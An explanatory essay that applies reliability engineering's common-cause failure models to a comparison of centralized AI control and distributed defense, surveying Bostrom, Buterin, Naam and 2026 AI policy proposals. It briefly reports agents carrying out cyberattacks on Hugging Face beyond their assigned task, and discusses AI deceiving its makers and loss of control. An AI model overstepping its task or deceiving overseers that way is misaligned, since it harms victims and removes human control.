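# Correlated and independent failure in central AI control and distributed defense

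## The two arrangements and the arithmetic of shared failure

Central control and distributed defense are two ways to protect a society against artificial intelligence (AI) that could do large-scale damage, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Under central control, governments try to keep such capabilities in few hands. Under distributed defense, the organizations that might be attacked assume the capabilities will spread and prepare for that. Both arrangements will sometimes fail, and much of the argument between their supporters is about how often they fail, how badly, and whether anyone can repair the damage. Engineers who design nuclear reactors and airliners have worked on a similar problem for half a century, and their vocabulary and arithmetic apply fairly well here.

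In a central control regime, one authority decides who may build, hold or use dangerous AI capabilities. For example, an international agency could require a license for every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a set amount of computing power. It could also inspect data centers and order developers to withdraw models.

Distributed defense is protection by many separate actors who each secure their own systems. Ordinary computer security largely works this way. A hospital, a bank and an electricity company each buy their own firewalls, install their own updates and keep their own backups. If AI makes attacks cheaper, each of them also uses AI to find the flaws in its software before an attacker does. Regulators may set minimum standards and vendors may supply the tools, but no single authority decides for all the defenders.

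Most real proposals fall between the two arrangements. A government could license only the few most capable models and leave the rest to defenders, or a developer could hold back a new model for some months while the maintainers of important software use it to repair their code. A central authority can also be divided internally, for instance when several agencies must all agree before anyone may use a capability. These proposals differ in how many separate things must go wrong before harm follows, and in how much those things have in common.

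### Redundancy, and what defeats it

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone brings down the whole system. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an emergency feedwater system, which supplies cooling water to a reactor when the normal supply stops. The system has two pumping lines that draw from the same tank through one intake pipe with a valve in it. If that valve sticks shut, neither line gets water. According to the manual, analyzing whether the valves further down the two lines might fail together is wasted effort, because the intake valve is the same type and whatever disables them could disable it too.

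The usual remedy is redundancy, which means providing more parts than the task needs so that some can fail without harm. In a 1988 circular, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, based its "fail-safe" concept on the failure of any single element, component or connection during any one flight, along with combinations of failures. The circular gave two or more engines, hydraulic systems and flight control systems as examples of redundancy, but added that a single design technique is seldom enough. Redundant systems also need isolation, which the circular also called "independence", so that the failure of one does not cause the failure of another. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced the circular and retains a no-single-failure requirement.

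Independence has a stricter meaning in probability. Two events A and B are independent, in the definition that NRC adopts, if and only if

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B).

Two failures are independent if learning that one has occurred does not change the estimated chance of the other. Isolating components from each other does not guarantee independence. Two engines on opposite wings may be unable to damage each other but still burn the same contaminated fuel. The chance that both stop in one flight is then far higher than the product of their separate chances, because the fuel that stops one will probably stop the other.

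Reactor engineers call the contaminated-fuel case a common-cause failure, meaning that several parts fail together because of one shared cause. The NRC applies four criteria when it collects such events from the American nuclear industry: two or more components fail, or are in a condition in which they would have failed if called upon; they do so close enough in time to put the success of their task in doubt; a single shared cause and a single coupling mechanism account for the failures; and the failures lie within the defined boundary of the components. The 1989 manual leaves out cascades, in which one broken part breaks the next, because engineers can usually model those connections explicitly. The omission matters somewhat for AI, since an attack that spreads from one company's network to another's is a cascade, and it destroys independence as thoroughly as a shared cause does.

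The "coupling mechanism" is the more useful half of the definition. The cause explains why a part failed, and the coupling explains why the same cause reached other parts. If a maintenance procedure contains a mistake and one crew follows it on every pump, the mistake is the cause and the shared crew and procedure are the coupling. NRC sorts couplings into functional ones (shared equipment or a common input), spatial ones (the same room, the same flood) and human ones (the same design, manufacturer, installer, procedure or management). Companies that all guard their networks with one vendor's AI model have a functional coupling. If they also learned their security practice from the same guidance, they have a human one.

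Human couplings have mattered a great deal in reactors and aircraft. Watson and Edwards (1979), who studied failures in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries, found that errors in design and maintenance were the predominant causes of what they called common-mode failures. People make such errors before the emergency, and often far from the control room. This suggests inexpensive remedies, such as changing the maintenance schedule without changing the equipment. The NRC manual describes a plant that services its three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. If the crew makes a mistake on the first pump, the test will probably reveal it before they can repeat it on the third, and possibly before the second.

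A rule that designers must provide for any single failure deals with these cases only in part. The American design criteria for reactors, as CustomsMobile reprints them, count several failures that result from a single occurrence as one failure, but the designer has to think of the occurrence first. NRC's *Item C-13* records that the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety was worried about identical components in identical or nearly identical conditions, and later also about control and protection systems that use the same sensors, domino sequences, and several failures from one fault. The single-failure rule cannot be used to predict the consequences and probabilities of such events, so engineers needed a number for how much the parts share.

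### The beta-factor model

According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led this work, and the first guideline on modeling common-cause failure appeared in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Fleming had devised the simplest model a year earlier, in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974), for systems with two redundant components. According to the NRC manual, which Fleming later co-wrote, it was the first model that analysts used for common-cause events in applied risk studies.

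Let p be the probability that a given layer of protection fails when needed. Fleming split p into two parts. A share β, called the beta factor, comes from causes that make all the layers fail together, and the rest comes from causes that make only this layer fail. So a shared failure has probability βp, and a given layer fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p.

A system of n layers can then fail in two ways. The shared cause can strike, with probability βp. Or all n layers can happen to fail at once for n separate reasons, with probability ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

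P(system fails) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The sum is an approximation because it double-counts the very rare cases in which both events happen. It is correct at both extremes. When β = 0, the layers fail independently and the formula reduces to pⁿ. When β = 1, they always fail together and the formula gives p, the same as for a single layer.

If three layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause all three share, so that β = 0.1. The shared cause contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the separate causes contribute 0.09³, or about 0.0007, for a total of about 0.011. The system fails more than ten times as often, even though each layer is as reliable as before and nine tenths of its failures still have separate causes.

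More layers do not help much, as the following figures for p = 0.1 show.

| Number of layers | System failure if independent (β = 0) | System failure if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.01007 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 |

The independent column falls tenfold with every layer. The other column levels off at 0.01, which is βp, and more layers cannot bring it lower because βp does not depend on n. With three layers in place, adding a fourth cuts the chance of failure by about 6 percent, while halving β to 0.05 cuts it by about 45 percent. At that point, money spent on making the existing layers less alike therefore reduces the chance of failure much more than money spent on another layer of the same kind. Even at β = 0.01, the three layers fail together about twice as often as independent layers would.

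The hard floor depends on the strong assumption that the shared cause always fails every layer. NRC notes that common-cause events in nuclear plant records do not always do so. The model gives reasonable, slightly pessimistic results for up to three or four layers, and is generally too pessimistic beyond that. A richer model distinguishes lethal shocks, which fail everything, from nonlethal ones, which each component has its own chance of surviving. Suppose that a nonlethal shock arrives with probability 0.02 and that each layer then has an even chance of failing. Each layer still fails from the shock with probability 0.01, as before. But the shock fails three layers together only one time in eight, and ten layers only about one time in a thousand, so extra layers keep helping. Analysts who used only nonlethal shocks found that they underestimated how often large groups fail together, and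 the recommended version of the model includes both kinds.

Estimating β requires failure records. Suppose that over some years the pumps in a pair have failed alone 18 times and together once. That makes 20 pump failures, two of them in the shared event, so β is 2/20, or 0.1. This estimate is correct if the operators test both pumps on the same day. If they test the pumps alternately, and check the other only when the one being tested has failed, the right estimate is 1/19, about half as large. Alternate testing provides about twice as many occasions to detect a shared fault, so one double failure in the records implies a lower rate. Even for pumps with years of data, then, β is uncertain by a factor of about two unless we know how the plants tested them.

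A value of β estimated for pumps is not a reliable estimate for AI. The NRC manual notes that β does not vary much between widely different types of component, but those are power plant components that fail by accident. An attacker looks for a flaw that the layers share, because finding it saves the work of breaking each one. The fraction of failures that are shared could therefore be much higher under deliberate attack than in ordinary operation. How much separate defenders have in common has to be measured, and the figure of 0.1 here only illustrates the formula.

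### Three structures

The formula above applies to layered defenses, where harm occurs only if every layer fails. Many AI risks are not structured this way, and the effect of a shared cause of failure depends on the structure.

*Redundant layers.* Someone who wants to use an AI model to make a pathogen must get the model to help, obtain the genetic material from a supplier that screens its orders, and then cause an outbreak that health authorities fail to contain. Any one barrier that holds prevents the worst outcome, so correlation between the barriers is bad here, for the reasons given above.

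Suppose criminals use AI to attack n separate hospitals. Each hospital falls with probability p, and each fall does harm h to that hospital's patients, whatever happens to the others. The expected harm is n · p · h. Correlation does not change this average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are related. It does change the spread around the average. With ten hospitals and p = 0.1, one falls on average whether or not the failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten hospitals fall is one in ten billion. If one shared cause accounts for all the failures, there is a one in ten chance that all ten fall together, and otherwise none do.

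Correlation leaves the expected harm unchanged only if the harms add. If ten hospitals in one region close on the same day, the harm is probably more than ten times that of one closing, because the patients have nowhere else to go. In that case correlation also raises the expected harm. A separate question is whether expected harm is the right measure when one possible outcome is total loss.

In the weakest-link case, several companies hold copies of the same dangerous model, and a thief who steals one copy can publish it for everyone. One failure therefore does all the harm. If n holders each fail independently with probability p, the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, that is 0.271 for three holders and 0.65 for ten. If the holders' failures always coincide, the chance is only 0.1, however many holders there are. Correlation lowers the chance of harm because the failures happen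 together, leaving more occasions with none.

The figures for three parts, each with a total chance of failure of 0.1, are these.

| Structure | Quantity | Independent | β = 0.1 | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant layers | Chance of harm | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| Separate sites | Expected number of sites lost | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weakest link | Chance of harm | 0.271 | 0.256 | 0.1 |

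The weakest-link row holds p fixed, so it shouldn't be read as advice to make all the companies alike. If they become alike by copying one mediocre security system, p rises for all of them and the advantage may disappear. The row gives a much stronger reason for having fewer holders. Going from ten independent holders to one cuts the chance of a leak from 0.65 to 0.1, and no plausible amount of correlation among the ten would cut it as much. This favors central control wherever a single escape is enough to cause failure.

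Real cases combine the two arrangements. Suppose each of a hundred hospitals has three layers of protection, and each layer fails with probability p = 0.1. If the layers inside each hospital are independent, each hospital falls with probability 0.001, and the expected number lost is 0.1. If the layers within each hospital share a cause, with β = 0.1, the expected number rises to about 1.1. If the layers stay independent within each hospital but the hospitals share causes, the expected number remains 0.1 but the chance of losing many at once rises. The effect of a shared dependency (a model, a supplier or an encryption method that many defenders rely on) therefore depends on whether it links the layers of one defender or links different defenders. A popular AI security product may do both if hospitals use it for several layers.

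Some disagreements about AI policy arise because people have different structures in mind, not because either side has made a mistake in probability. A person thinking about stolen models will want few holders, while a person thinking about ransomware will want many defenders who do not all depend on one product.

### Two expected failure profiles

An arrangement's failure profile is how often it fails, how much is lost each time, and whether anyone can undo the loss. Supporters and critics tend to assume a profile for each of the two arrangements, but both profiles are hypotheses.

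A central control regime is usually expected to fail rarely but completely. One authority can concentrate expertise and inspectors, and it has only one set of procedures to get right, so failure should be uncommon. But if someone deceives or corrupts the authority, or takes it over and uses the capabilities for themselves, no other safeguard remains. The worst outcome is lock-in, in which people can no longer change the conditions they live under. In the model, the regime is a single layer unless its designers have built separate layers inside it.

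The corresponding hypothesis about distributed defense is that it fails often but in limited ways. Among thousands of defenders, some will always be careless or unlucky, so breaches will be common. Each breach should harm only part of the system, and the rest can learn from it and recover. The exception is that a shared dependency may fail for all the defenders at once, in which case they fail as a single defender would.

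The formulas don't establish any of this, because p and β are inputs. A central authority with poor inspectors could fail often, or only partially, missing one illegal laboratory while stopping nine. Defenders who seem separate could have a β near zero or near one. Evidence that central regimes in other fields fail often, fail partially, or recover after failing would count against the first hypothesis. Evidence that apparently separate defenders regularly fail together would count against the second.

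## The case for central control

Supporters of central control usually start by claiming that some technologies are too dangerous for a world of many independent actors, even if nearly all of those actors are careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this claim in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black one through luck.

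Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and by 2019 only nine states had nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In what Bostrom called the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed anyway, and the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people who keep the materials.

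The example shows what a black ball could look like, but not how likely one is. Bostrom left that question open, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that the urn holds none.

### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom hypothesized that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he meant anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

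The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot watch their territory closely enough to stop every determined individual or small group, and no reliable mechanism makes them cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so widely that some people, whom Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would give them the means. Other technologies could be dangerous even without such people. If a state could destroy its rival's arsenal by striking first, for example, governments with ordinary motives might do it out of fear.

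Bostrom considered milder remedies and found that most would only partly work. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. Controls on materials fail if the materials are everywhere, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Even halving the number of such people would do little. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so he treated each power of ten as about equally likely. There are about four powers of ten between a million and eight billion, and halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of one. It would therefore remove around 8 percent of the risk, consistent with his estimate of 5 or 10 percent.

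In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom concludes that a general defense against catastrophic technologies needs two capacities that the world lacks. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual. He imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings in real time, and officers would review anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, watching everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. The other capacity is global governance, because someone could start a pandemic that kills billions from a single state that refused to police its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy. Under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose the scheme on every other state would be enough.

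Bostrom also argued against waiting for the danger to appear, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet after decades they had agreed only on limited disarmament. But he called his argument only one consideration, and did not say whether it outweighs the dangers of surveillance and world government.

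Some of his suggestions are far more modest. Governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. AI companies already do something similar when they let customers use a model over the internet but keep the model file to themselves.

### The weakest link in numbers

Supporters of central control worry about the number of holders even when each one is trustworthy, because the chance of at least one catastrophe grows with that number under the weakest-link formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that 1,000 organizations have a dangerous capability and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it catastrophically. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent.

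| Number of holders | Chance of at least one misuse, if independent | If half of each holder's risk is shared by all | If all misuse it together or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% | 0.1% |

As with the smaller numbers in the previous section, the figure for 1,000 holders is so high because each holder's chance of misusing the capability is independent of the others'. If they could only misuse it all together, 1,000 holders would be no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one.

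Real holders are not equally risky, which makes catastrophe more likely for the same average risk. If 999 holders would never misuse the capability and one certainly would, the average risk is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of catastrophe is 100 percent. This supports screening holders as well as limiting their number.

Moderate reductions in the number of holders also achieve little when there are many. If each holder has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, halving 5,000 holders lowers the total risk only from 99 to 92 percent, while halving 100 lowers it from 9.5 to 4.9 percent. Keeping the total risk from 1,000 holders to 1 percent would require each to be about 100 times safer, with a risk of one in 100,000. People who accept the argument therefore tend to ask for a handful of holders or none, and moderate licensing does not satisfy them. The figures of 1,000 and 0.1 percent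 are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bostrom did think it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If a million people had the capability, a rate of one in a million would produce the same 63 percent risk as 1,000 holders at 0.1 percent each.

### The unilateralist's curse

One of many independent actors can cause harm without being malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen judge the idea harmful, but one judges it beneficial and goes ahead. The paper's real cases include Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that a few could do little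 harm.

In one model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value, V, plus an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is positive. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents and 97 percent with twenty. The agents are not biased toward acting, but a single positive estimate is enough for the action to be taken, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of agents.

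If five agents share their estimates and act only when the average is positive, their independent errors partly cancel. The chance of wrongly acting falls to about 1.3 percent, compared with 58 percent if the five decide separately. This is a good argument for collective decisions, because even a well-informed agent deciding alone is wrong more often than the group.

The unilateralist's curse is a weaker argument for an enforcing authority. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each agent voluntarily holds back. In one version, the true values and the errors in agents' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each of two agents should then act only if its own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. People acting in good faith could follow such a rule without enforcement. An authority becomes necessary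 if some agents are selfish or malicious, or do not know that others face the same choice.

The same model is also an argument against central regimes that need everyone's consent. If any member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group rejects too many good ideas. One of the paper's examples is the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

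The historical evidence is mixed. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether the unilateral disclosures of nuclear secrets they described had done harm. According to an online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, they also conceded that past experience does not clearly support their principle. The calculation holds for actions whose true value is negative, but historically many people who acted against the majority turned out to be right.

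Some people who want fewer AI projects compare building a very capable AI to drawing from an urn of possible systems, some of which would turn against their makers. If each project draws one system, and each draw has a 5 percent chance of being catastrophic, ten projects have about a 40 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. This calculation assumes that the draws are independent, but companies that train their models in much the same way may share the same flaws. In that case, ten projects add much less risk than ten independent draws.

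It also assumes that the share of bad balls is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and rejected the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. This can also be a reason for having fewer projects. Bostrom noted that a leading developer in a race may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A single project would have no domestic rivals, but it might combine everyone's computing power and reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and a rival country might speed up in response.

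### What current proposals would centralize

Supporters of central control disagree about what the authority should control, partly because they fear different things. Those mainly worried about misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, can accept a careful agency that holds the capability and keeps others away from it. Such an agency does not reassure those worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it, because a well-meaning agency could lose control too. They tend to want nobody to build the system, at least for now. A third group wants to curb the power of AI companies and their owners.

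The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit mainly concerned about losing control of AI, has drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, before it is safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and forbid some research. This would centralize the power to restrict AI development. Someone who corrupted the inspectors would gain influence over the rules but would not gain access to a superintelligence.

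Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American law with a similar purpose. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI because, Casar says, humans could not control it. By the weakest-link argument, a ban in one country is not enough if developers elsewhere can build superintelligent AI.

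In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called on the US government to seize the AI companies without compensation under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. He described AI as a weapon of mass destruction, but he argued mainly from sovereignty, saying that a few rich owners control a technology that affects everyone and that the public should take it from them. The calculation that risk rises with the number of holders gives little support to this argument, because he objects that too few people have the power already. Nationalization would put it in even fewer hands, and would improve matters only if voters can control their government better than they can control the companies.

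Amodei's proposals are less centralized. In June 2026 he published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside a regulatory framework from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), the framework called for outside testing of the most capable models and an FAA-style government agency that could block or withdraw them. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt almost all developers.

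By September Amodei had become more worried about loss of control. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) gives two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents of this kind could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

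Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for AI legislation in a November essay, published shortly before the Democrats were due to take over both houses of Congress (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the law would require developers to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as the risks of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. The last principle would allow training or deployment to be blocked when a model's capabilities pass a threshold and its safeguards have not kept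 up.

Amodei supports voluntary agreements too, but he argued that one company backing out is enough to put the public at risk, which is the weakest-link argument applied to a handful of firms. He did not call for a single controller. The companies would keep their models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that individual states could go further than federal law and that developers would remain liable in court for harm caused by their carelessness. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubted that they would constrain an unwilling company. He thought that developers could game the risk reports, and that the companies already hosting evaluators were not giving them the full access they had promised.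 If he is right, the effective part of the proposal is the power to block, which no American law yet provides.

### Three premises

The strong version of the case depends on one failure being enough to cause disaster. Bostrom argued that if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb after a year's work, most cities would probably survive, and he doubted that this would threaten civilization. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he thought civilization would probably not last more than a few years. The 63 percent is the chance of disaster for the germ, but only the chance that the first of several bad events occurs for the bombs or for attacks on hospital computers.

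The center must also fail rarely. If its failures are no worse than those of 1,000 independent holders, it does better than they do whenever its own chance of failure is below 63 percent. But that chance grows the longer the center must last, and a 1 percent chance of failure each year, independent of other years, gives a 63 percent chance of failure within a century. Theft of the capability and capture of the authority both count as failures. Bostrom conceded that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group took it over, political progress might end for good. The center must also find nearly all the holders, since an agency that shuts down 900 of 1,000 still leaves a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

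Finally, the case for central control requires that defenders be unable to contain a breach. Bostrom considers a world vulnerable only until protection becomes affordable, though he thought this might never happen for nuclear weapons. He also urged governments and researchers to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, which would be pointless if defense could never work. Stanton reported that in November Amodei went further, saying that AI systems could be the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to want a single controller.

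## The case for many separate defenders

Supporters of distributed defense believe that defenders can contain most breaches, and that a single controller would be more dangerous than the breaches. The best-known strategy of this kind is d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) explained that "acc" stands for acceleration, and that "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or "differential" (speeding up some technologies more than others). Under d/acc, engineers and funders would favor inventions that make attacks harder and don't need a powerful authority to run them.

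### The technologies

Buterin's plans are most detailed for disease. Buildings would filter their air and disinfect it with a kind of ultraviolet light, cities would test sewage for new pathogens, and software would search public data for early signs of an outbreak. Researchers would publish vaccine recipes that local laboratories could follow, and people could take the vaccine themselves as a nasal spray. He hoped a vaccine could be available less than a month after an outbreak began. Cleaner air would slow the disease in the meantime.

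In computing, he wants phones that keep secrets in a separate chip, browsers that stop programs from reading the rest of the computer, and something better than passwords. He also favors zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a person prove, for example, that she is a citizen of a country without revealing who she is. As evidence of progress, he pointed out that anyone able to break into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars of cryptocurrency, yet most of it had not been stolen in over a decade. Thieves have still taken a good deal, so the record fits the expected pattern of frequent but limited failures. It may not carry over to hospitals, because a careless wallet owner loses her own money, while a careless hospital passes much of the harm to its patients.

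Buterin recommends countering false information with tools like Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. He also recommends protecting people from war by helping them live without long supply chains, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from the collapse of those chains.

### Why not one protector

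Buterin thinks that easy defense makes free government possible. Switzerland can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains protect it, and his opposite example is the open steppes of Eurasia. Where defense is hard, Buterin (2025) expects in *d/acc* that people will fight one another until the strongest rules. He and Bostrom both think that a world in which attacks are easy ends in catastrophe or central rule, but Buterin wants to use technology to make defense easier so that nobody needs a central ruler.

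He also argued that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and gave Covid as an example. Research that several governments funded may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. The WHO's delay is the stronger evidence, because the origin of the pandemic is still in dispute, while the WHO's mistake reached every country that relied on its advice.

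AI could also make a bad ruler much harder to remove. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and they could never watch every distant province. Buterin feared that with AI to interpret surveillance and robots to fight, a board of five people could control a whole country, and the board's opponents would have nowhere to regroup. In each of nine polls he ran on social media, a majority preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolize it. The polls were small, and they measure how much people distrust a monopoly, not how dangerous it would be.

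### Short timelines and unequal rivals

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin accepted as fair the criticism that his list of defensive technologies is very valuable if powerful AI is fifty years away, but that nobody will finish them in time if it is five years away. He replied that he gives some weight to both possibilities, and that people who want to delay AI need a plan for the time they gain. In 2025 he said the most compelling argument against his essay was the AI safety community's version of this criticism, which holds that if superintelligence is about six years away, speeding up good technologies is not enough and someone also has to slow down the dangerous ones.

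Buterin's first choice for doing that was to make the people who use, offer or develop AI legally liable, along with the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm. A hospital that might have to pay when an AI hijacks its computers has a strong reason to secure them. Liability does little to restrain armed forces, though, which he thought were the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would support a system for cutting the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Under that system, computers would need approval from several international bodies to keep running. He described both measures as temporary. So even the inventor of d/acc doesn't claim that separate defenders could cope unaided if superintelligence arrived within a few years.

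Buterin also doubts that many rival AIs would keep each other in check. If all of them improve at the same constant rate, a system that starts 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead. But AI that helps to improve AI may grow faster as it becomes more capable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in each period a system multiplies its ability by one plus its current ability. Over four periods, a system that starts at 1.0 goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, while one that starts at 1.1 reaches about 4,436. The second system is then nearly two and a half times as capable as the first, and the gap keeps widening. Nobody knows which kind of growth to expect.

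His experience with Ethereum gave him another reason for doubt. The network is safer if its members run different programs, because a bug in one then cannot stop them all. The share running the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people in the community worked to reduce it. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, was less pessimistic about rival AIs and thought it possible that many of them would compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance, even long after they had surpassed humans.

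### Naam's plural AI

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam has fewer reservations. In *Plural AI*, an interview from November, Naam (2026) called the concentration of power the greatest risk and argued that giving many people access to AI makes everyone safer. His family left Egypt, then a dictatorship, when he was three, and he grew up hearing stories of a government that lied to its citizens.

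Naam sees AI as an information technology, closer to the printing press than to nuclear weapons. In the interview he read aloud from a 1501 papal document in which Alexander VI warned that the press could spread evils as well as useful books and concluded that the Church had to control it. Naam thought the pope was right to fear for the Church but not for the world. Nobody could kill millions of people with a printing press, though, and Bostrom's argument concerns technologies that would let someone do that, so the comparison helps only if AI is not one of them.

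Naam argues that the people behind many current cyberattacks trick closed commercial models into helping them, rather than using models that anyone can download. Restricting downloadable models would therefore leave many attackers with their tools, while hospitals and small software projects might lose theirs. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do, but he thinks defense has the advantage in the long run.

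Naam would also love developers to use each other's AIs to check one another, though he did not claim that companies already do this reliably. If one company's model has a hidden flaw or deceives its makers, a rival's model might notice. A world with a single AI, which the interviewers called an "uncorrectable monopoly", has no such outside check. Mutual checking works only if the models have different blind spots, and similar training can give them the same ones.

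Naam considers several companies with closed models much less risky than one company, and he sees downloadable models as a further improvement, though he does not think that everything must be open. He and his interviewers also doubt that one company will dominate, because customers can easily switch from one language model to another. This argument does not address Buterin's worry about a developer whose AI improves itself so fast that rivals cannot catch up, because such a developer would not need to keep its customers.

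Naam's short undated essay *two ai futures to choose from* put the burden of proof on people who want a single AI. He argued that the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. He conceded that a world with many AIs would have accidents and malicious use. Asked what would change his mind, he said he would have to really believe that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

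### Resilience and markets

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on the fear of tyranny. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) contrasts nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, with resilience, which limits the harm when someone misuses it. They consider nonproliferation hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to train models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. They also think it makes society more fragile, because relying on a few closely guarded models means that a failure in one can do widespread damage. They would put more of the defense where attacks arrive. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Their confidence depends partly on their forecast that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, which would give defenders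 time to adjust.

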